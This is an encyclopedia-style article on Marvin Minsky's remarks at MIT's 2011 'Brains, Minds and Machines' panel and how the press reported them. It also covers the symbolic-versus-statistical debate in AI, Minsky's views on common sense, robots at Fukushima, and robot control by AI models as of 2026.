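# Marvin Minsky at MIT's 2011 "Brains, Minds and Machines" Symposium

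## The symposium and the state of AI in 2011

"Brains, Minds and Machines" was a symposium held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 3 to 5 May 2011. It opened with "The Golden Age", a panel of six pioneers in the modern study of mind and brain. They included Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), a mathematician by training and a founder of artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do what takes intelligence in people. People still cite this anniversary event, partly for the complaint that AI had stalled and partly for the linguist Noam Chomsky's attack on the statistical methods that had by then taken over much of the field.

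### What the symposium was for

MIT turned 150 in 2011 and celebrated with 150 days of events, including six symposia. The first five covered economics and finance, cancer, women in science and engineering, computation, and exploration, and the last was "Brains, Minds and Machines". According to InfiniteMIT's transcript of the panel, *Brains, Minds and Machines*, three MIT professors organised the symposium: the linguist Irene Heim, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, and Tomaso Poggio, who works on learning in brains and machines.

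MIT News, in *Of minds and machines*, called the symposium partly a launch party for the Intelligence Initiative, or I2, a new programme spanning AI, cognitive science and neuroscience. According to MIT (2013), the programme began when the provost, Rafael Reif, challenged the faculty to come up with new visions. Poggio and Tenenbaum proposed bringing MIT's brain scientists and computer scientists together, and the School of Science paid for it. The Kurzweil Library (2010), in *Brains, Minds and Machines*, reposted an advance notice that gave the programme's goals as understanding where intelligence comes from, building more intelligent machines and improving the way groups make decisions. The organisers' account of AI's shortcomings was therefore also an argument for the new programme.

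In his welcome, Poggio listed recent successes in AI: Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion; Google's search engine; Watson, the IBM system that had just beaten two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*; and systems that recognise gestures or help cars to see. He said that each performed at human level "in a narrow domain" but none was intelligent, and that how the brain produces intelligence and how to build an intelligent machine were still unsolved problems. After fifty years, he said, it was "time to try again", with curiosity-driven basic research that would this time combine computer science with neuroscience and cognitive science, and would study vision, planning, language and social intelligence together.

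Poggio gave academic research in AI and machine learning much of the credit for the systems he listed, but argued that they did not add up to a mind. Later in the symposium, Tenenbaum explained that engineers can reach expert performance at a well-defined task if they have enough resources, but that nobody had a robot that could learn languages, play chess, dance and negotiate a job offer. Poggio also suggested that enthusiasm for AI infects scientists about every 25 years, as influenza does. He said Minsky's work had started the first wave in the 1960s, neural networks and machine learning had brought a second around 1985, and a third was due, in part because computing power had grown so much. In an essay the following year, *Brains, minds, and machines*, he added large datasets and better mathematics of learning as reasons.

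Others at MIT also thought the field had shrunk. MIT News wrote that "artificial intelligence" in 2011 generally meant the technology that focused a camera or let a caller book a flight by voice. Scientific American's report on the opening night, *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the symposium's question as "Whatever happened to AI?" Two years earlier, MIT had launched the Mind Machine Project, one attempt at a fresh start, with $5 million and a five-year timetable. Its members included Minsky and his MIT colleague Patrick Winston. Neil Gershenfeld, one of its leaders, told MIT News in *Rethinking artificial intelligence* that the group wanted to "rewind to 30 years ago" and revisit ideas that had frozen.

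The disappointment came partly from early promises. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, had predicted in the 1960s that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought no field could have lived up to such hype, and he called the actual results "not dazzling, but still impressive". The psychologist Steven Pinker, who would moderate the 2011 panel, was more critical, saying that since the 1980s researchers had cared more about getting products to market than about principles that might also explain the human mind.

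### The panel

Pinker asked each panellist for about ten minutes on the origins, discoveries and open problems of their field. They spoke in order of age:

- Sydney Brenner, a biologist who helped to work out the genetic code and made a roundworm with 302 neurons into a standard animal for research on nervous systems. He won a Nobel Prize in 2002.
- Marvin Minsky, by then an emeritus professor at MIT's Media Lab.
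- Noam Chomsky, the MIT linguist who argued that children are born with a universal grammar, his name for the inborn principles that he holds all human languages share.
- Emilio Bizzi, an MIT neuroscientist who studies how the brain and spinal cord control movement.
- Barbara Partee, a linguist at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, who brought the tools of formal logic into the study of meaning.
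- Patrick Winston, an MIT computer scientist known for early work on how programs can learn concepts. He had directed MIT's AI Laboratory for most of its existence.

The talks left about fifteen minutes for questions. Pinker had time to ask two, one to Brenner about the distance from worms to people and one to Chomsky and Minsky about the field's turn to statistics. *Remembering Marvin Minsky* (2016), from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, describes the session as one of the best attended of the series.

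### Symbolic AI and statistical learning

In his introduction, Pinker said that the six all explained life and mind in terms of information, computation and control. This shared approach did not settle how a program should acquire its knowledge, a question that had long divided AI researchers.

In symbolic AI, people write knowledge into a program as explicit symbols, rules and descriptions, and the program reasons by applying the rules to the symbols. Such programs could prove theorems in Euclidean geometry, and Minsky said in a Web of Stories interview that this line of work dated back to around 1958. In statistical learning, the programmer supplies a model with adjustable numbers and a procedure that fits those numbers to data.

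Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google and a speaker at the symposium, illustrated both approaches with English spelling in his reply to Chomsky, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (Norvig, 2011). The symbolic version is the schoolroom rule "I before E except after C". The statistical version is a short table of letter frequencies from a trillion words of text. "Ie" is almost four times as common as "ei", which fits the rule. After a "c", however, the rule is usually wrong, because "cie", as in "science", "society" and "ancient", is almost three times as common as "cei". On these figures, "I before E" alone is right about 79% of the time, and adding "except after C" lowers that to 75%.

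The counts are therefore more accurate than the rule, but a child can remember the rule, and a table of frequencies doesn't explain why English is spelled as it is. Norvig acknowledged this, writing that a larger table covering every sequence of four letters might be ten times as accurate but would still offer little insight. An account that offered insight would have to include sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from, and it could be either statistical or non-statistical.

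Two terms that people often run together need separating here. A statistical model is one whose numbers are set by fitting it to data. A probabilistic model assigns probabilities to possible outcomes instead of giving one fixed answer. Norvig's example of the difference is Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. Physicists estimate the constant G from experiments, so the law is a statistical model in this sense. It is not a probabilistic one, since it gives a single exact force.

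Models of language are usually both. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed simple ones in the 1940s. If the probability of each word depends on the two words before it, a vocabulary of 100,000 words requires a quadrillion (10¹⁵) probabilities, one for each possible triple. Nobody can write those down by hand, so the only practical method is to estimate them from text, with some allowance for the many triples that never appear in it.

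By 2011 statistical methods had prevailed among people who built language systems. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, recalled that the field's main conferences had very few statistical papers in 1990 and almost nothing else a decade later. Kenneth Church, in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), cited a study of some 16,500 papers that dated the start of the shift to 1988. The study credited two papers with starting it, one of them his own, but he was uneasy that the shift had left little room for other approaches.

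Norvig's essay also tallied the methods used in working products. Every major search engine and speech recogniser used trained, probabilistic models. Machine translation covered about 4,000 language pairs, and a statistical system was the best for all of them except Japanese–English, where a system that combined statistics with written rules did equally well. Watson was probabilistic and trained throughout. Norvig had spent about fourteen years trying to make logical rules work for language before he switched to statistical methods, and he reported seeing nobody switch the other way.

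Partee gave the audience much the same picture as Church and Norvig. Her account may deserve a little more weight because, unlike them, she did not belong to the winning side. She was "pretty sure" that the most successful search engines did no formal analysis of meaning.

In 2011, "statistical" mostly referred to methods other than neural networks, which are statistical models built from many simple connected units whose connection strengths are learned. Speech recognisers relied on hidden Markov models to infer a likely sequence of hidden causes (the words) from a sequence of observations (the sounds). By Church and Liberman's account, neural networks had lost ground in the 1990s to methods with more manageable mathematics. By 2011, better training techniques and faster chips were only beginning to bring them back.

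### Common sense

Minsky's own criticism of AI centered on common sense, and he refused on principle to begin with a strict definition of it. In *Commonsense-Based Interfaces* (Minsky, 2000), he invented a logician who demands one, and replied that definitions can do harm when you don't yet know what you are talking about. Instead, he gave examples of things any child knows. You can pull something with a string but not push it, string is not good to eat, and if you steal someone's string, the owner will be annoyed.

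A longer example starts with the sentence "Fred told the waiter he wanted some chips." Readers assume that "he" is Fred, that Fred and the waiter are a few feet apart in a restaurant, and that the chips are potato, not wood. They also assume that Fred wants one ordinary portion in the next few minutes, not particular chips. The sentence states none of this, and hardly anyone notices making these assumptions.

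Common sense here means the everyday knowledge and reasoning that people take for granted, including skills as well as facts. Minsky admitted that its boundaries are vague. In *Part VI. Common Sense* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter of a later book, he described it as what we expect other people to know and regard as obvious, which differs from one community to another. Much of it, however, hardly varies. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus (2015), later critics who took up the same theme, ask whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

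### Minsky's work before the panel

Minsky was 83 at the time of the symposium and had worked in both traditions. In 1951, as a young mathematician, he built the SNARC, which the University of Pittsburgh's *Hall of Fame* lists as the first randomly wired neural network learning machine. It simulated synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Each simulated synapse had a number for how readily it passed on a signal, and the machine learned as reinforcement changed those numbers. His doctoral thesis at Princeton was also on neural networks.

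After that he worked mainly on symbolic AI. Around 1960 he and John McCarthy started the group that became MIT's AI Laboratory, and in 1969 he received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. That year he also published *Perceptrons* with the mathematician Seymour Papert, and people still argue about how the book affected neural network research.

The perceptron was Frank Rosenblatt's design of 1958. In its simplest form it is a single unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. A simple procedure adjusts the weights until the answers come out right, if they can. Minsky and Papert worked out what such machines cannot do. The standard textbook illustration has two inputs, and the unit should switch on when exactly one of them is on. Call the threshold t:

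- With both inputs off the total is zero and the unit must stay off, so t is greater than zero.
- With either input on alone the unit must switch on, so each weight is at least t.
- With both inputs on the total is then at least 2t, which is above the threshold, and the unit switches on when it should stay off.

No choice of weights overcomes this limitation. Adding an intermediate layer of units solves the problem, but researchers at the time had no widely known way to train such a layer.

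Church and Liberman say the book dampened enthusiasm for perceptrons by arguing that the simple machines were too limited and that more complex networks would in general be impossible to train. Popular Science's *The Legacy Of Marvin Minsky, Who Helped Found Artificial Intelligence* credits it with laying the foundation for neural networks. The first account is more convincing because it describes what the book argued, and interest did decline. It is harder to say how much of the decline the book caused. Church and Liberman also quote the neural network researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks people find ways to dismiss good ideas when hardware is too slow and software is hard to get. The book's proofs still hold, but its pessimism about training was no longer tenable after 1986, when a workable method for training networks with several layers became widely known.

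Minsky's two later books for general readers set out a theory of how the mind works. *The Society of Mind*, from the mid-1980s, argues that intelligence in both people and machines arises from the interaction of many processes, not from a single one. *The Emotion Machine* (2006) develops the idea further and includes a long chapter on common sense.

Minsky saw uses for neural networks as well as symbolic AI. In the 2000 article he explained where each works, using a bed as an example. Millions of tiny fibres hold up the sleeper, and removing any one of them makes no difference. He wrote that statistical methods and neural networks may work well on problems like this, where many causes each have a small effect. Symbolic reasoning does well where a few causes each have a large effect, as with the bed's four legs, since removing one matters a great deal. He thought that most everyday problems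 lie somewhere between the two, and that a machine would need several ways of representing each problem so that it could switch when the first failed.

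## What Minsky said on the panel, and how it was reported

Minsky spoke second, after Brenner, and began by saying that he had too many notes. He had no plan and warned the audience that he would stop mid-sentence when his time ran out. Most of the talk in InfiniteMIT's transcript consists of anecdotes. His one complaint about the state of research comes near the end and concerns robots.

### The talk

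Minsky started with Brenner's roundworm. To map its nervous system, Brenner's group had to cut the animal into very thin slices and trace each nerve by hand from one slice to the next. Minsky and McCarthy already had students working on computer vision, so Minsky visited Brenner and suggested that he take on a couple of them to automate the tracing. Brenner refused, saying that if computer people came into his lab, his own students would realise that the other subject was "much more exciting and easier". MIT News reported that Brenner grinned and nodded at the story. A few minutes earlier, however, Brenner had said that the map took 20 years because mechanising the work, which his group had tried to do, was impossible in the 1960s.

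Several of the stories were about how long researchers used to be able to spend on a problem. In his second year at Harvard, Minsky sat down at a table with Andrew Gleason, who had come first in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, three or four years running. Gleason was working on Hilbert's fifth problem, which concerns continuous groups, such as the rotations of a sphere. The problem is, roughly, whether continuity alone guarantees that such a group is smooth enough for calculus to apply. Minsky asked how long a solution would take, and Gleason said nine years. Minsky had never met anyone so close to his own age with such a long-term plan. By Minsky's account, the solution took eight years.

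When Minsky and McCarthy had summer jobs at Bell Laboratories in 1951 or 1952, someone told them not to work on any problem that would take less than 30 years. Minsky explained that the country was prosperous after the war, and large companies that were monopolies, or acted like them, could afford long projects. By 2011, he said, a young academic had to earn tenure within six or seven years, and it was hard to get even a five-year grant, once the standard length. This is the closest he came in the talk to explaining AI's troubles, though he did not make the connection himself.

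He then turned to science fiction. As a boy, he had found ordinary novels all the same, because in each one something goes wrong, someone tries to fix it, and something else goes wrong. Science fiction, he said, was about everything else. He got to know Isaac Asimov, who lived nearby, and several times invited him to see the robots at MIT, which could play a very slow game of ping-pong. Asimov declined, saying that he was imagining really intelligent robots and was sure that Minsky's were stupid. "Which they were," Minsky told the audience.

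This led to the remark that the press picked up. On 11 March 2011, less than eight weeks before the panel, an earthquake and tsunami had wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan, and three of its reactors had melted down. Minsky asked why there were no robots to send in and fix them. He answered that robotics had made a lot of progress in the 1960s and 1970s, and "then something went wrong". He said students at Carnegie Mellon University and everywhere else were slaving over robots that played basketball or soccer, danced or made funny faces, without making them smarter. In his view, the students did not realise that they needed "something like artificial intelligence". He wanted "a return back to the old days".

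In this passage, robotics is the field that stalled, and AI is what the roboticists were missing. The remedy is a little odd, since Minsky had just agreed that the old robots were stupid. He presumably wanted to revive the ambition of that period rather than its machines.

His last topic was consciousness. Brenner had predicted that nobody would ever solve the problem of consciousness and that it would disappear. Minsky agreed that it was a bad word. In his recent book he had counted 35 things that people mean by it, such as remembering what you have just done or making certain kinds of choices, so almost everything we don't understand about the mind ends up under one label. He thought the word was mainly useful for deciding who is a criminal. A driver who runs someone over by accident might lose a licence, but one who does it on purpose did it "consciously". He was complaining that psychology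 still relies on such old words when he broke off and said he was "down on the 10%" of his notes, probably meaning that he had covered a tenth of them.

The transcript has some obvious errors. *The Emotion Machine* appears as "The Motion Machine", and the "Frederick Poe" in a list of science fiction writers must be Frederik Pohl, but neither error affects the meaning.

Minsky did not mention common sense, statistical methods, the dangers of AI, or when machines might match people. He mentioned neural networks only as the subject of his doctoral thesis. Princeton's mathematicians had asked John von Neumann whether the thesis was mathematics, and he replied that if it wasn't yet, it soon would be. Pinker did list common sense among Minsky's research interests when he introduced him, and Partee named it as one of the kinds of knowledge that make word meanings hard to formalise.

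### Winston's simulation and diagnosis

Winston spoke last. He said he was disappointed that Minsky had not got as far as assessing the past 20 years of progress in AI, so he would use some of his own time to simulate Marvin, "and here it is". His next words in the transcript are "And that concludes my simulation". The joke needs a silence between the two, though a transcript can't show whether he added a gesture. The meaning is clear enough from his next remark, in which he conceded that many people would contest the view that there had been no progress.

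The harshest verdict of the evening was therefore Winston's impression of Minsky. Winston had been Minsky's student and may well have guessed right, but Minsky himself gave no such verdict on the panel. The question about statistics was meant for Minsky as well as Chomsky, but Chomsky's answer took up the remaining time. Pinker closed by joking that the audience would have to make do with Winston's interpretation of what Minsky would have replied. That interpretation was a silence about 20 years of AI, so it is not evidence of what Minsky thought of statistics.

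Winston's view was milder. He thought nobody would deny that there could have been more progress, and he traced the problem to the 1980s, when AI turned out to be useful. In his view, the field never recovered from the commercial distraction. The Cold War also ended, and sponsors who had enjoyed being "princes of science" began to want short-term goals and demonstrations.

He thought the most insidious problem was that researchers had begun to group themselves around techniques instead of problems, which he called "mechanistic Balkanization." Neural networks, probabilistic inference and genetic algorithms each got their own conferences. People at a conference about one technique tend to pick problems that the technique can handle and leave the fundamental ones alone. Universities then advertised jobs by technique too. In about 1995, while he was on a hiring committee, Winston had a nightmare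 in which Jesus applied to MIT for a professorship and the committee sent him the standard rejection letter, adding that it wasn't looking for a theologian that year.

Winston gave no figures for these claims. His point about sponsors fits Minsky's memories of Bell Laboratories, and his point about techniques fits Minsky's complaint that roboticists were ignoring AI. But specialists can also spend decades making a technique work, and neural networks, which were on Winston's list, now control the most capable robots.

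As a remedy, he proposed that AI researchers study what separates humans from other primates, and even from Neanderthals. He drew on the paleoanthropologist Ian Tattersall's account, in which modern humans lived alongside Neanderthals for about 100,000 years and made much the same stone tools, with almost no improvement. Then something changed about 60,000 years ago, probably in southern Africa and in a population of a few thousand at most, and within 10,000 years the Neanderthals were gone.

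Winston took from Chomsky the idea that the new ability was to combine two concepts into a third, without limit and without disturbing the originals. Winston himself added that people who can combine concepts can describe events, then string events together into stories, and then blend two stories into a new one, which is at least a kind of creativity. He therefore wanted to build story understanding into machines.

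He did not think symbols alone would be enough. If you hear that Sebastian kissed Erin, you know at once that he touched her, and it feels like looking at an imagined scene, not like working through a deduction. A man raising a glass looks nothing like a cat with its mouth open under a leaking tap, but people see that both are drinking. Winston said this was because the same story, about thirst and liquid moving into a mouth, fits both.

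His method was to describe a behaviour, state the computational problem behind it, propose a solution, and then build a system to find out what the solution had missed. After several rounds, researchers should look back and extract the principles. Otherwise they would be like the Romans, who could improve their catapults but couldn't understand them without Newton's mechanics.

The proposal had a mixed reception. A post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*, objected that Roger Schank had tried something similar at Yale and that the work had faded out in the 1980s. Schank replied that his research was still thriving. Winston continued with the idea. In a 2015 lecture on story understanding, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, he credited AI with half a century of "enormous progress". That is hard to reconcile with his simulation of four years earlier,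 unless the simulation was mostly a joke at Minsky's expense.

### The press versions

The best-known version of Minsky's remark comes from Stephen Cass's report for Technology Review, "Unthinking Machines", which appeared the day after the panel. In the passage that Language Log reproduced, Minsky says there was a lot of progress in the 1960s and 1970s before something went wrong. The quotation omits the words "in robotics" and ends before he says that roboticists needed AI. In an article about the lack of progress in AI, the remark reads as a criticism of the whole field.

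Language Log read it that way, and replied that most people in related fields believed the opposite. They thought the logic-based AI of the 1960s and 1970s had stalled, and that practical progress had resumed in the 1980s with the turn to statistics. This is a fair challenge to Winston, who blamed the 1980s, but it doesn't answer Minsky, who was talking about robots.

Mike Travers, a former student of Minsky's, sent the blog a correction on another point. He wrote that Minsky did not champion formal logic and considered it as much of a sidetrack as robotics. Minsky cared about the structure and rules of the mind, so statistics could be a useful tool but not the centre of the subject. Travers's account is second-hand, but it is a better guide than Winston's silence to how Minsky might have answered Pinker.

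Scientific American kept "in robotics", but it too left out the part about needing AI. Big Think's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Failure?* made a worse mistake by attributing to Minsky Winston's complaint about the field's over-specialisation in areas such as neural networks and genetic algorithms. The Kurzweil Library's *Unthinking Machines* (2011), a short abstract of the Technology Review article, attributes the complaint correctly.

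MIT News published its account a week after the panel and did not mention the robots. It described Minsky as the only panellist who "seemed content to reminisce" about the 1950s and 1960s, a description that fits most of his ten minutes.

### Robots at Fukushima

Robots were already at work in the reactor buildings when Minsky asked why nobody could send any. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, told the symposium the next day that iRobot's machines were measuring radiation at the plant. But he also pulled a set of keys from his pocket and said he was not at all confident that he could design a robot to do the same.

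In a later essay, *[FoR&AI] Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, Brooks wrote that iRobot heard a week after the tsunami that its robots might be useful, and rushed six to Japan. Four weighed 18 kg each. They opened doors, measured radiation and sent back pictures of pipes and of the plant's old analogue dials, which nobody could otherwise read. The other two weighed 157 kg each and could run an industrial vacuum cleaner, move debris and cut through fences. Brooks had a stake in the company, but he also quoted Satoshi Tadokoro, a roboticist who sent in his own machines later that year and thought the shutdown would have taken considerably longer without the small robots.

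People steered these machines, watching the camera images and deciding where to go and how to turn each door handle. The software could build maps, plan a path, set a fallen robot upright and lead it back if it lost contact. So Minsky was right that no robot could carry out repairs, but wrong if he meant that none could go in. Brooks shared Minsky's low opinion of showy robots. He wrote that the humanoids companies displayed on stage usually had about six people controlling them from offstage, and would have been no use at Fukushima.

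Since then the plant's operator, TEPCO, has made steady progress in removing the fuel that did not melt. TEPCO emptied the storage pool at unit 4 in 2014 and the one at unit 3 in 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel transfer work begins at Fukushima Daiichi unit 2*. In June 2026 it began removing the 615 fuel assemblies at unit 2. The crane there is remote-controlled because radiation makes it hard for workers to stay near the pool for long, according to Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026). Suzuki (2026) reported in *Fukushima nuke plant struggles to clear radioactive waste debris* that wreckage from the 2011 explosion still covers the upper floors of unit 1, and that TEPCO must clear it before reaching the 392 spent assemblies in the pool.

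The melted fuel is much harder. About 880 tonnes of it, mixed with other debris, lie in the three reactors. Insurance Journal (2024) described TEPCO's first attempt to collect a sample, using a claw-tipped arm like a fishing rod. TEPCO aimed to retrieve at most 3 grams, and work paused when a camera on the arm failed. Two rounds of sampling have retrieved about 0.9 grams in all, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). That is roughly a billionth of the total.

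A larger arm went into reactor 2 on 2 October 2026. It is 22 metres long, weighs 4.6 tonnes and has 18 axes of movement. IRID (2026), the Japanese institute behind it, had been working on it since 2017. The arm will spend about half a year cutting away rails and cables with water jets and scanning the interior. TEPCO hopes to take out several more grams in 2027. At reactor 3, TEPCO flew small drones inside the containment vessel 21 times in March 2026. The footage showed a hole up to three metres wide in the bottom of the steel vessel that had held the fuel, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's summary of Japanese reporting, *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026).

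After fifteen years, robots at Fukushima inspect, cut, lift and collect tiny pieces of debris, and the reactors are still far from clean. Minsky blamed students for not making robots smarter, but that can be only part of the reason. An arm also has to reach many metres through an opening in the containment vessel, get past the obstacles inside and keep working in intense radiation, and a smarter controller would not remove those difficulties.

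### What robots can do in 2026

Minsky's remark that roboticists needed something like AI has held up. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the change in robotics to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google had taken a language model that could also process images and trained it to produce robot movements directly. Engineers call the result a vision-language-action model. Such models are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of data, so this was not a return to older approaches to AI.

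Google DeepMind's latest model of this kind is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) pointed out that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or how fast the robot worked. Without those figures, it is hard to tell how close this is to ordinary factory use.

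The laboratory results are more uneven. Another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gave DeepMind's figures for individual tasks, comparing the new model with an earlier one:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

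General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) described how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams thought the results after five rounds were "astonishingly good". *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a more systematic test, in which each model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model got five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting.

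Progress has been especially fast since September. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, tracked five benchmarks and measured the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. General-purpose language models took the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground added that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real, rather than simulated, robots remain unsolved.

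## Minsky's case that AI had neglected common sense

Minsky left most of his notes unread on the panel, but he had discussed common sense in two long interviews in the six months before it. NOVA, the American television science series, interviewed him on 3 November 2010 for a programme about Watson, and Web of Stories filmed him from 29 to 31 January 2011. His earlier talks and articles give more detail.

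### The argument

In NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Minsky said that no machine could do the commonsense reasoning of a four- or five-year-old. His example was again the string that can pull but not push. In Web of Stories' *Why can't machines do things that babies can?*, he explained that a child understands that a taut string can't get longer, so pulling it must either move the object or break the string. When you push, the string curls up, and pushing a loop takes no force. He knew of no program that understood this much about the physical world.

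Minsky thought AI had developed backwards. In the undated Edge piece *Expertise vs. Common Sense*, he recalled that an early program did calculus well enough to earn an A in MIT's first-year course. Another, from the mid-1960s, turned algebra problems written in English into equations and solved them. It could not handle sentences about anything else, and attempts to extend it failed because it contained too little knowledge of how people use everyday language. By 1980 there were thousands of specialised programs, but none could do what a typical five-year-old does. In 2000, Minsky attributed this to expert programs working inside small, tidy worlds, whereas a child building a toy house has to combine knowledge of shape, balance, time and much else.

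He partly blamed money for the neglect. He told NOVA that almost all his students from the 1950s through the 1970s became professors, but almost none did after that because the universities were full. Companies could no longer start projects that would take ten years to pay off. In Web of Stories' *What I think is wrong with modern research*, he added that researchers now had to write a new proposal every year.

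He also blamed the researchers, saying that each believed in a single magic method, such as statistics, simulated evolution or formal logic, and tried to solve every problem with it. He called this "a disease that has spread through my profession". In Web of Stories' *The opportunities for research within Artificial Intelligence*, he called such methods "monotheistic fads" and included the rule-based systems of the 1980s, so he was not simply asking for a return to symbolic AI. His slides for an April 2008 talk, *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?* (Minsky, 2008), list a fault for every approach: rule-based systems don't scale up well, formal logic is too rigid to exploit analogies, and statistical methods don't support good abstractions.

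Minsky had made this complaint for years, sometimes more harshly. "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s," he said in a speech at Boston University, according to The Kurzweil Library's *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003), a digest of a Wired News report. He was milder in an interview with Discover around the time of *The Emotion Machine* (2006). Asked whether AI had gone bust in the 1980s, he said no, it had run out of high-level thinkers.

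Minsky's account varied from one telling to the next. He dated the start of the decline to the 1970s in the 2003 speech, to around 1980 on the slides, and to partway through the 1980s in the NOVA interview. He told Edge that only about a dozen people in the world were working on everyday common sense, but he told Discover that several thousand were trying to get logical systems to do it. Perhaps he left the logicians out of the smaller figure. His impressions, though formed at the centre of the field, are better evidence of what he valued than of how much research there was.

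### Ways to think

Minsky's design for a machine with common sense starts with an enormous store of everyday knowledge, which he guessed in the Discover interview might hold 50 million "little anecdotes or entries". In a new situation, the machine searches the store for the five or ten old stories that seem most relevant and reasons by analogy with them.

His 2000 article gives the example of Jack, who needs money, shakes his piggy bank, and is disappointed when it makes no sound. The story leaves out that coins rattle and that a silent bank is empty. Minsky thought a reader probably understands it by remembering a similar event, and that such knowledge would be hard to split into separate logical axioms. For this search of memory to work, each item needs links to other items. The 2008 slides list some of these links: the goals an item might serve, the things it resembles or could be mistaken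 for, and the errors it might cause.

A machine also needs more than one way of using its store of commonsense knowledge. In *'I want an anti-fad fad'*, Minsky said that people have perhaps 20 or 30 strategies for learning and solving problems, and a higher level of management that chooses among them. *Computing commonsense* (Singh, Minsky and Eslick, 2004) described how a program might do this. It would contain a vast number of small processes, perhaps millions, with only some active at a time. Each active set is a "way to think", such as drawing an analogy, running a mental simulation or restating the problem. Processes called critics recognise particular kinds of failure, and others called selectors then switch on a different way to think.

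The design keeps several linked descriptions of the same situation up to date, so that when one line of thought fails, the machine can switch to another quickly instead of starting again. If you need to move a piano, for example, you may think of your friend Bob as strong, as someone who knows other people, or as out of town this week.

Singh and colleagues worked through a case in which a simulated robot, Blue, wants a tower three blocks high and has built one of two:

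1. Blue's store includes the knowledge that putting a block on top of a tower makes it higher.
2. Blue has never built a tower of exactly three blocks. It replaces "three" with "several", which may lead it to a method that it already knows.
3. It reaches for a blue block. Its arm is at full length and its hand is still empty, so a critic reports that the method has failed.
4. Blue has no other easy way to reach the block. A selector switches it from physical to social thinking.
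5. Another robot, Pink, is near the block and would lose little by helping. Blue points at the block and says that it can't reach it.

This sequence is an illustration written by people, not the output of a working program. In 2004 many of the critics existed only as English sentences, and the team was still building the simulated world. Minsky told Discover that with five good programmers he could build the whole machine in three to five years. That seems optimistic, because the critics and selectors have to recognise what has gone wrong and what would work instead, which is hard and itself takes common sense. Singh and colleagues suggested that the program could learn from experience which critics and selectors were useful, but they gave no results.

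### Building the store by hand

Typing in 50 million items at one a minute would take about 830,000 hours. A staff of 420, each working 2,000 hours a year, could finish in about a year if nobody had to check, classify or link anything.

Douglas Lenat began Cyc, the best-known attempt to give computers common sense, in Texas in 1984. By the time of the Discover interview, more than twenty years later, it had a couple of million carefully classified items, such as "When it rains, you get wet." That was about 4% of Minsky's figure, and at the same pace the rest would have taken another five centuries. Minsky also thought that Cyc lacked answers to the questions a three-year-old asks. For example, a computer needs an explanation of why people try to stay dry in the rain but not in the shower.

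Push Singh's Open Mind Common Sense project instead asked volunteers from the general public to contribute statements through a website, with the aim of giving machines common sense. Researchers extracted a network of linked concepts from these statements, and several MIT projects used it. Its successor, ConceptNet, later provided the basis for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test for language models that had learned from ordinary text.

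Neither project produced the machine Minsky wanted. He told NOVA in 2010 that some projects had tried commonsense reasoning but none could solve difficult problems, because each relied on one kind of pattern-matching. His theory implied this result, since a program with a store of commonsense knowledge but without several ways to think would still get stuck.

The figure of 50 million may also be too high. In the 2000 article, Minsky wrote that no repeatable experiment had shown people retaining more than about one bit of information for every two seconds of prolonged learning. Someone learning at that rate for 16 hours a day would have about 210 million bits after twenty years. Divided among 50 million items, that is about four bits each, half of what a computer normally uses to store one letter. Either people know fewer things than he guessed, or they work out much of what they seem to know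 from a smaller number of general memories, in which case typing in items one at a time is the wrong approach.

### The reply from statistics

Mark Liberman answered the shortened press quotation in a Language Log post, saying that most researchers credited statistics with getting AI moving again. His point matters less for the panel talk than for the interviews and slides, where Minsky did say that AI as a whole had declined. Liberman was reporting a majority opinion and had some sympathy for the minority. He had sympathized with the unfashionable side in the 1970s and 1980s, and he didn't assume that unfashionable meant wrong.

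Minsky agreed with the majority that formal logic and rule-based systems had run into trouble, but he disagreed that statistics was the way out. The majority was right if progress means products that work, but by 2011 nobody had made much progress toward matching a five-year-old's common sense, with or without statistics.

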